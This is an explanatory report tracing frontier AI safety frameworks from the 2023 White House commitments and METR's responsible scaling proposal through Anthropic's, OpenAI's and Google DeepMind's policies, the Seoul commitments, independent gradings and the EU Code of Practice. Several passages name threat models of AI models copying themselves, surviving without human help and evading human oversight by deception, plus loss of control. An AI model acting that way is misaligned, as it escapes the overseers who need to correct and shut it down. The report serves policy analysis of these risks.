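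The White House let the companies decide almost entirely what standard they had to meet. A company could satisfy the red-teaming promise with a week of testing or six months, and could choose its own experts. Even the promise to cover specified risks did not set a level of safety that a model had to reach.

The White House had some control over the text, as it changed the scope for the September signatories. But the document has no procedure for amending the commitments of companies that had already signed. Those companies could change their testing whenever they liked, and could have withdrawn altogether, though this would have brought some bad publicity.

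Companies did not have to submit plans, so no public body could reject them, and the text contains no penalties. Zients promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, but Michigan Public found no clear outline of how the White House would do so. Bender and another expert who spoke to Tech Brew expected little from the commitments and had more confidence in the Federal Trade Commission, which had opened an investigation into OpenAI that month. The commission polices deceptive business practices, so it might have acted against a company that lied about its testing, but it would have been much less likely to act against one that tested very little and said so.

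## The first company frameworks and the British request of autumn 2023

The White House commitments allowed a company to release a model even after finding a dangerous ability in it. METR, which was called ARC Evals until December 2023, came up with the idea of companies deciding beforehand which test results would make them stop. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published on 26 September, credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content. Anthropic had published a policy based on the idea a week earlier, after taking advice from METR.

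### The proposal for responsible scaling

METR called such a framework a responsible scaling policy. Its proposal contained most of the parts of later frameworks, including limits on dangerous abilities and a pause if the safeguards were not ready. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check and criticise each policy, and it did not want companies to change their policies hastily or in secret.

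METR gave the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would have to make sure that no user, including its own staff, could get this help, and that nobody could steal the weights. If it could not prevent users from getting this help, it could not let anyone use the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to stop developing models with that ability until its security improved. For more extreme abilities, such as automating AI research, a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

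METR hoped this approach would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because development would stop only if dangerous abilities appeared. That argument depends on accurate tests. METR acknowledged that the science was very new and tests might miss real warnings or constantly raise false alarms.

METR also suggested that a developer could keep going if it thought the progress of less careful rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

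METR designed these policies as a first step that companies could take themselves, and did not intend them to replace regulation. It reworded its explanation of this point in October, after readers worried that it was offering the policies as a substitute. Regulators could later draw on tested practices and hire people who had used them, but METR expected outsiders to want higher standards than companies had set for themselves. It hoped that public authorities would start from the companies' texts and make them stricter.

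### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic built its policy around numbered AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Level 1 was for systems that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet reliable enough to add much risk.

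A model reached level 3 if it either substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. It counted any ability that someone could bring out with extra work costing less than 1% of the model's training cost, because a thief could probably remove the model's refusals for that amount.

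Level 3 required one set of safeguards for possessing a model and another for using it. Before training such a model, Anthropic would tighten security until criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. Before using the model, even internally, Anthropic would have leading experts spend dozens of hours on each topic trying to get it to help cause a catastrophe, and would proceed only if they failed. Anthropic left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training a level 3 model. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

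Anthropic planned to test a model every three months and after each fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computation. It aimed for the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units, for example, the tests should trigger at 10. A model tested at 9.9 units would not trigger them, but it would be tested again at 39.6 units and trigger them then, still below 60. This works only if Anthropic can estimate how a dangerous ability grows with compute, which is hard for an ability that no model has yet had.

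If a test triggered before security for the next level was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could resume without the extra safeguards, but only after writing new tests and updating the policy. Its board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, another governing body. If a model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

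The policy made less allowance for competition than METR's proposal did. Anthropic said it would not lower a model's level just because other companies' models were equally dangerous. It could foresee loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

Anthropic credited METR and "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States, but did not specify what it took from them. The White House's contribution is easier to trace, because Anthropic acknowledged that its level 2 measures overlapped substantially with the July commitments. These measures applied to models that Anthropic did not think could cause a catastrophe. The level 3 threshold and the promise to pause had no counterpart in the White House text.

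### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's first versions

OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Both companies, like Anthropic, have since replaced these first versions.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) | Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Misuse, such as weapons and cyberattacks; self-copying and autonomy | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biological weapons; cyberattacks; faster AI research |
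| Thresholds | One safety level for the whole model | Four grades for each risk, from low to critical | Seven "critical capability levels" across the four risks |
| Testing | Every 4x in effective compute and every three months | As often as needed, including at every increase of more than 2x in effective compute | Aim of every 6x in effective compute and every three months of further tuning |
| Halting | Pause training or delay deployment until the next level's safeguards are ready | With safeguards in place, deploy only at medium or below and develop further only at high or below | Put work on hold, or add measures such as more precise tests |

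OpenAI graded each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. For biological weapons, a model was graded high if it enabled someone with an introductory university course in biology to create a known threat, and critical if it enabled anyone to do so. OpenAI could still release a model graded high if refusals or restrictions on who could use it brought the grade down to medium. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and had not settled the tests. Its sample scorecard had "X%" in place of results.

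As in the 2025 version, OpenAI's leaders made the final decision. They could act without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group, but the board could reverse their decisions. OpenAI also promised independent audits of its test results, at intervals that the advisory group would set.

Google DeepMind described its thresholds in some detail. One was the ability to significantly speed up AI research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of improvements in algorithms. The company also listed several levels of security and of control over use, but had not yet decided which levels each threshold required. It left protection against misaligned AI for a future version, and did not expect to put the framework into operation until early 2025.

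Google DeepMind's halting rule was the loosest of the three. If a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, the company could stop or run more precise tests to make sure that the model had not reached the threshold itself. Retesting is sensible if the first tests were crude, but it meant a warning did not have to slow anything down. Anthropic's policy had a similar option but required a pause first.

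The commentary *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind assessed abilities one at a time, while Anthropic based its levels on a broader assessment of the model. Assessing each ability separately lets a developer match the safeguard to the danger. Under Anthropic's scheme, one dangerous ability was enough to trigger all the level 3 measures.

### The British request

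In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, Britain's Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups attended the summit. The countries there agreed the Bletchley Declaration, an initial shared understanding of frontier AI and its risks.

The government wanted each company to cover nine areas. Six of them, including red-teaming, security and watermarks, matched promises many of the companies had made at the White House. The other three were monitoring for misuse, checks on training data and "responsible capability scaling", the government's name for what METR had proposed.

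Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their answers on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Inflection was a late addition. On the same day the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which describes practices in each of the nine areas. Anthropic had sent its answers three weeks before that paper came out, in a letter dated 5 October, according to Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. Anthropic may have known some of the paper's content when it wrote them, because the government consulted companies while drafting it.

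The government described capability scaling as "something several are already putting into action". *AI Safety Policies*, a review of the companies' answers by Cambridge University's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, found that only Anthropic had published a capability scaling policy. Both statements could be true, since OpenAI was working on a framework it had not yet released. The reviewers scored the answers against the government's recommended practices and gave Anthropic 82% and Google DeepMind 75%. Anthropic lost marks mainly on training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about user data.

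In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer on scaling, Anthropic wrote that it was "heartened" by the government's support for the idea, but described its own policy as one it was "unilaterally adopting".

### What the British paper added

Most of the paper's advice on capability scaling had appeared a month earlier in METR's proposal or Anthropic's policy. The UK Government advised companies to set thresholds in advance, attach safeguards to each, leave a margin in case a model overshot one, and name people responsible for key decisions. It presented the paper as a "potential menu" of practices that companies already followed or researchers had discussed, and did not recommend any particular combination.

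The paper's main addition was a role for governments. A company would tell the relevant authorities when a model met a threshold and what safeguards it proposed, then inform them again before deployment. METR had asked companies to tell the authorities if they chose to continue despite the danger. Anthropic had promised to consult governments before loosening its policy in an emergency, and to work with police or security agencies on serious misuse. Neither had called for a report to government every time a model crossed a threshold. The paper acknowledged that there was not always an authority to receive such a report, although Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced a British AI Safety Institute the day before the paper was published.

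The government also wanted companies to consult outsiders, including public authorities, when they set their thresholds. It reasoned that the public bears many of the risks and would share in the benefits. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity specialists and invited comments, but had not offered governments a say in setting its thresholds.

Another suggestion was to reassess a model after adding safeguards and release it only if the remaining risk was acceptable, for instance "as low as reasonably practicable". This was only partly new, because Anthropic already required experts to attack a level 3 model with its safeguards switched on. But the paper covered a wider range of harms than Anthropic's policy, which dealt only with catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper's example of a threshold concerned cyberattacks or fraud.

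The paper also proposed wording thresholds so that observers with the same information should agree on whether a model had reached one. Anthropic's threshold of a 50% success rate on self-copying tasks would probably meet this standard, but its misuse threshold, a "substantial" increase in risk, probably would not.

Anthropic had committed to pausing, while the British government only suggested that companies "make preparations to pause", for example by warning customers that they might lose access. The government's text specified no testing intervals and no minimum level of safety. A company could have followed every suggestion about scaling and still set its thresholds so high that no model would reach them for years.

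*Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), from MIRI, an American institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, called most of the government's requests "fine asks" but argued that some priorities lay outside company policies. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, on the forum LessWrong, raised the more basic objection that developers kept scaling by default, and even the most conscientious gave only "vague conditions under which they'll stop". On this view, a developer should have to justify continuing. The British paper's section on reporting went partway by suggesting that companies explain to governments, before training a model, why the risk was acceptable, but it gave no government the power to refuse.

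### How much the British government decided

The government chose the topics of the request, but it did not originate the most important one, responsible scaling. METR's post links to a speech by Donelan on the idea, so she was promoting it at about the time METR published it. METR later edited the post, so the link doesn't prove that she spoke first. The request gave official support to the policy Anthropic already had and raised a new subject for companies that had no such policy.

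The companies set their own standards and could change them. Anthropic needed its board's approval to revise its policy, and OpenAI needed approval from its leadership. No public body could reject a policy or punish a company for breaking one, and the new AI Safety Institute's job was to test models and do research. In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the British government had welcomed voluntary measures "on an interim basis", which hinted at firmer rules to come but did not indicate what those rules might require.

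The request seems to have led companies to publish more. *On the UK Summit*, a commentary that was lukewarm about parts of the event, counted the push for company policies as "strong substance" because outsiders could now compare the answers and press for improvements. It is harder to show that the request changed the frameworks themselves. OpenAI was already developing its framework in October, and the version it published in December refers to METR's proposal and the White House commitments. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, traces the origin of frameworks to Anthropic, OpenAI and METR in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

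Google DeepMind's framework is the best evidence of British influence. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the company was following "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", which was the British term. In the framework, Google DeepMind cites the government's paper first, ahead of METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. But it also thanks METR for its expertise, and it published the framework a week before the next summit, in Seoul. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss the framework there. The framework's rules did not include the government's main addition, alerting outside bodies when a model met a threshold. Google DeepMind wrote only that it was "exploring internal policies" on this.

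## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the frameworks published by the Paris summit

In 2023 Britain asked companies to publish their safety policies. At the next AI summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced on the first day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. The other thirteen had until the following summit, in Paris in February 2025, to write theirs.

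Nine of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments had also signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. Three days before the Paris summit, MLex (2025) reported that four more companies had joined: the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

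### The text, paragraph by paragraph

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and some definitions. The preamble contains the promise to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" before the French summit. It also repeats all eight White House items, in the same order, as "current best practices".

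The commitments cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This is slightly wider than the White House wording of July 2023, which covered only models better than those already on sale. But a company whose models were less capable than the leading ones could still argue that it had no frontier models and so did not need to write a framework.

Paragraph I covers risk assessment. Companies will assess a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider how well their safeguards work and what outside evaluators, including the governments of the countries where they are headquartered, have found. The company frameworks already included testing during training, and the White House commitment on red-teaming already included outside testers. Government testing had started slowly. Four major developers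 had agreed at Bletchley to let the British AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet provided this access by late April 2024.

In paragraph II, companies promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk, unless adequately reduced, would be "deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close each model is to reaching them. They should explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". The British paper of October 2023 had already suggested consulting public authorities on thresholds, but neither the White House list nor the first company frameworks included such a promise.

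The Seoul definitions allow thresholds based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has breached them. A Seoul threshold can therefore differ from a capability threshold. Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, but its safeguards block almost every attempt to get that help. It has crossed a capability threshold, yet the company may judge the remaining risk tolerable.

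Paragraph III of the Seoul commitments commits companies to explain how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights. The White House signatories had also promised to protect their weights, but only the company frameworks had tied the level of protection to a threshold.

Under paragraph IV, companies will continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The White House list contained no such commitment, though METR had proposed one and Anthropic had adopted a version in 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the promise "a strong pre-commitment". The wording is firm, with no "as appropriate" and no exception for a company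 whose rivals are less careful. But companies set their own thresholds, and a company that sets them high enough may never have to stop.

In paragraphs V and VI, which are more general, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risks, contribute to best practice and international standards, and assign staff and resources to carrying out the commitments. The first frameworks already included some of this, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

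Paragraph VII commits companies to publishing how they implement the preceding commitments, unless the added risk or the loss of trade secrets would outweigh the benefit to society. Companies should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". This extends the White House promise of transparency, which covered reports on individual models, to how a company runs its framework.

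Under paragraph VIII, companies will explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, judging whether the framework is adequate, and checking that the company follows it. This is the clearest addition to the earlier texts. METR had wanted outsiders to be able to check and criticise company policies, but under the White House commitments companies did not have to explain what role outsiders played. Because of the words "if at all", a company could keep this promise by writing that outsiders play no role, though critics would still learn something from that.

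Most of the rest came from the companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, describes the commitments as inspired by the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) concludes that a framework written to the Seoul specification would contain the core elements of the existing ones. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), OpenAI vice-president Anna Makanju welcomed the commitments as a step towards wider use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year".

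### The thresholds that governments promised

On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks without safeguards, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit. The ministers named two abilities that could pose such risks: meaningfully helping terrorists and other non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deception or self-copying. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

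The British government described the plan more boldly than the ministers did. It announced in its press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers did not use the word "shared" in their passages on thresholds, and they promised proposals at most. Donelan, the Technology Secretary, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

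Government thresholds would have let outsiders judge the thresholds that companies set. If 27 countries had agreed that a model poses a severe risk once it gives a biology undergraduate real help with a known pathogen, anyone could have seen that a company framework with a looser threshold didn't meet that standard.

Before the Paris summit, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, urged governments to agree on interim thresholds, even imperfect ones. CFG's *AI risk thresholds* proposed using abilities that regulators and companies already treated as warning signs, such as self-replication or helping to synthesise biological agents, together with a limit on training compute. It pointed out that experts in radiology and food safety also set interim limits by consensus where experimental data are scarce.

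The governments had no thresholds to present in Paris. The final declaration, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), contains none, and the signatories wrote of the companies' promises only that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there", meaning at Bletchley and Seoul. The word "note" alone is weak evidence that governments had lost interest. eTrade for all interprets it as diplomatic language just short of ignoring something, but the leaders at Seoul had also used it in the declaration they adopted on the first day, where they "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments" in the copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

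France renamed the Paris summit the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and the adoption of AI. According to the think tank CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, many signatories of the Seoul commitments had complied with them, but none presented its framework at the summit. They talked about innovation and showed new products instead. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet confirm in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025) that the programme excluded any follow-up on the promised frameworks. Yet according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the summit series had been intended partly to give companies a place to present and improve their frameworks.

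The United States, home to many of the leading developers, and Britain, host of the first AI summit, declined to sign the Paris declaration. One of Britain's objections was that the declaration did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The American objections reportedly concerned multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53, which followed later in 2025, did not supply shared thresholds either.

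### Who published a framework

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with frameworks by September 2024. Three of them had published before the Seoul summit. The fourth, Magic, published in July 2024 but did not sign the commitments until February 2025.

The Paris deadline was 10 February 2025. Nine days later the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, released its findings on the sixteen original signatories. Ten of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, according to The Midas Project (2025). *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, breaks down the same results: six companies had met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Midas gave six companies an F. The best grade was Anthropic's B-, because even the published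 thresholds were vague and left gaps.

More frameworks appeared after the deadline, including the final version of xAI's, released in August 2025. The table shows where the twenty signatories stood in December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| | Signed in May 2024 | Signed in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
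| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) | |
| Published no framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.AI |

Accounts differ on whether six or eight companies broke the promise, depending on whether IBM and Samsung are included. None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework, but neither did some companies from France, the Emirates and the United States. By then, seventeen Chinese developers had made separate voluntary commitments at home, including one to define "realistic safety risk baselines".

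All twelve companies that published frameworks had signed the commitments by December 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two well-known developers that had not signed, had not published frameworks either. This is consistent with the summit causing companies to publish, but it doesn't prove it, because companies willing to write a framework were also more likely to sign.

### How the twelve texts differ

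METR checked which common elements each of the twelve frameworks contained in December 2025. The last column of the table below gives the part of the Seoul text that most closely matches each element.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it | Seoul text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | I |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI | I |
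| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia | II |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver | III |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None | III |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia | IV |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI | IV |
| Accountability | 12 | None | VI |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 | None | Preamble |

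The elements that every framework contains are the easiest for a company to promise. In Paragraph IV, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot contain. Only six of the twenty signatories have frameworks with conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Magic and Nvidia have conditions for halting development only, and Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions for halting deployment only.

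Frameworks that share an element can still differ considerably. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a biological threshold at models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use a weapon. Microsoft rates a model as high risk if it meaningfully helps someone at roughly that level with a known weapon, or an expert with a new one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Microsoft can deploy models rated low or medium under its usual rules, while a high or critical rating leads to further review and safeguards.

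Meta's critical threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes it describes. Suppose Meta builds a model that can help a small group produce a dangerous pathogen, and a rival's public model can already do the same. Meta's model might not reach the critical threshold because it is not unique, even though it would give attackers another tool.

Companies that wrote frameworks after Seoul seem to have taken much of the content from earlier ones. Microsoft grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI did in 2023. G42's biological threshold refers to someone with "only introductory biology experience", and OpenAI's first framework had referred to an introductory university course in biology. Naver tests its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, which is close to what Google DeepMind had planned in May 2024. The Seoul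 text contains none of these details. The similarities don't prove copying, since the companies consulted some of the same experts.

### Independent grades

METR's counts show whether a framework contains an element but not how good it is. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the commitments, using standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management.

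The researchers scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: how companies identify risks, analyse them, reduce them and organise responsibility for them. A framework received 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% for addressing it partially, 50% for addressing it moderately, and so on up to 100%. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored the fourth, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

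| Company | Score | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Amazon | 18% |
| OpenAI | 33% | Nvidia | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | xAI | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | Magic | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Naver | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Cohere | 8% |

These scores are low, but Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that goes beyond current practice in AI. They offer a fairer comparison with a hypothetical framework that combines the best existing answer to each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Most companies could therefore do much better by copying each other.

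The researchers scored only the frameworks themselves, so a company with careful staff and a vague document would do badly. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind because its framework described threats and monitoring in more detail. AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence of companies' safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

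Paragraph II of the Seoul commitments calls for outside input on thresholds, but almost every company scored zero on seeking outside guidance about how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning research and industry forums. No framework documented a process for setting the acceptable level of risk. Companies may have consulted their governments privately, but the frameworks do not show it.

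No company scored above 50% on halting. OpenAI commits to stopping development at its Critical threshold but has no provision for withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, and only if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI's framework allows weaker safeguards if a competitor goes without equivalent ones, as did the May 2025 version of Anthropic's that the researchers assessed. Paragraph IV has no such exception.

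The companies' responses to Paragraph VIII varied more. G42 committed to a yearly external audit of whether it followed its framework. Anthropic promised a similar review about once a year, but limited it to procedure, excluding "substantive outcomes". OpenAI planned outside checks of its security and tests of its safeguards, but no audit of whether it followed the framework as a whole. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

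In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic AI risks, published a wider assessment. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies completed. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, which may have made the grades harsher. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who publish their model weights, whose customers can build their own safety controls. But SaferAI, working from the texts alone, also ranked Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and found serious weaknesses in both.

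### What Seoul changed, and for which companies

Governments had more influence over the topics frameworks covered than in 2023. Every signatory agreed to cover thresholds, safeguards, halting and accountability. Thirteen of the original sixteen had no framework when they signed, and seven of those had published one by December 2025. The commitments probably affected whether these companies had a framework at all. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written theirs, and the commitments mostly ratified them.

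Even the newcomers could still choose which risks to cover. The numbered paragraphs of the Seoul commitments refer to "severe risks" without listing any, although the next day the ministers named chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight. Cohere, for example, left out nuclear and self-replication risks because it considered the research on them too immature.

The companies also set the standard. Their home governments could offer input only "as appropriate", and the companies decided when it was appropriate. Ministerial thresholds might have changed this, but none existed.

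A company can rewrite its framework without anyone's approval, but under the preamble it must publish the change and give its reasons. This was a new public promise for most signatories, and not all of them kept it well. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened commitments without clear justification. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. The month before, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber tests. By July 2026, FLI's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

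The Seoul text gives no public body the power to reject a framework or penalise a company that fails to publish one. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". The job of checking on the companies fell largely to organisations such as METR, SaferAI and the Midas Project, which could embarrass a company but not compel it to act.

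## The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit. Under the Act, a public authority can fine AI companies, which nobody could do under the Seoul commitments. But the Act contains little about what a company must write down. Most of the detail on safety frameworks is in a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission.

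### The duties in the Act and three ways to meet them

Article 55 of the Act places four duties on companies whose models carry systemic risk. They must test the models, including with deliberate attacks; assess and reduce the systemic risks to the EU that could come from developing, releasing or using them; track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay; and provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. INNOQ's *Article 55* summarises these duties, which do not include writing a safety framework. METR lists frameworks, reports on each model and rules on internal governance as additions from the Code.

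A risk is systemic under the Act if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The law presumes that a model above the European compute threshold carries such a risk, although a company can contest that presumption.

Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives a company three ways to show that it meets its duties. It can rely on the Code until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. A company that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

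Meta did not sign the Code, so it has to take this last route, but it still has all four duties. It could do without some of the Code's requirements, such as risk tiers, if it convinced the Commission that another method controlled its risks adequately, though the Code may still guide the Commission's judgement. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in dealings with the Office, infers from the Office's questions that it expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters in another way.

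### Nine months of drafting

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) appeared on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on assessing risks, and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio chaired the one on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former Member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. Each group also had two vice-chairs.

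The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text with a statement by the chairs and vice-chairs. The Commission had appointed them nine months earlier as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. They published three drafts before the final version, using feedback from companies, civil society and other experts.

The text changed considerably in the last four months. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, had sixteen commitments for the most advanced models, and the final version has ten. This is weak evidence that the Code became more lenient, because the drafters could have merged commitments without dropping their content. The removal of key performance indicators from the third draft is stronger evidence, because a fixed indicator would have given the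 AI Office a measure of whether a company had done enough. The chairs instead "sharpened the reporting Commitments", so the Office receives more information but has to decide for itself what is adequate.

In their statement, the chairs wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not attribute any particular change to companies or civil society, so crediting company lobbying with this change would be a guess.

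The chairs also disclosed that they had drafted the text for about 5 to 15 companies, and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. Estimates suggested that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years, so the chairs urged the Commission to raise it or make it easier for companies to show that their models did not belong in the group. Rules that suit a few rich developers could heavily burden a smaller company whose model was well behind the frontier.

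### Four risks that companies cannot leave out

The Seoul commitments left companies to choose which severe risks to cover, but a company that signs the Code must assess at least these four:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more harmful;
2. loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
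3. cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
4. harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health, fundamental rights or democratic processes. It then develops scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm, and estimates the probability and severity.

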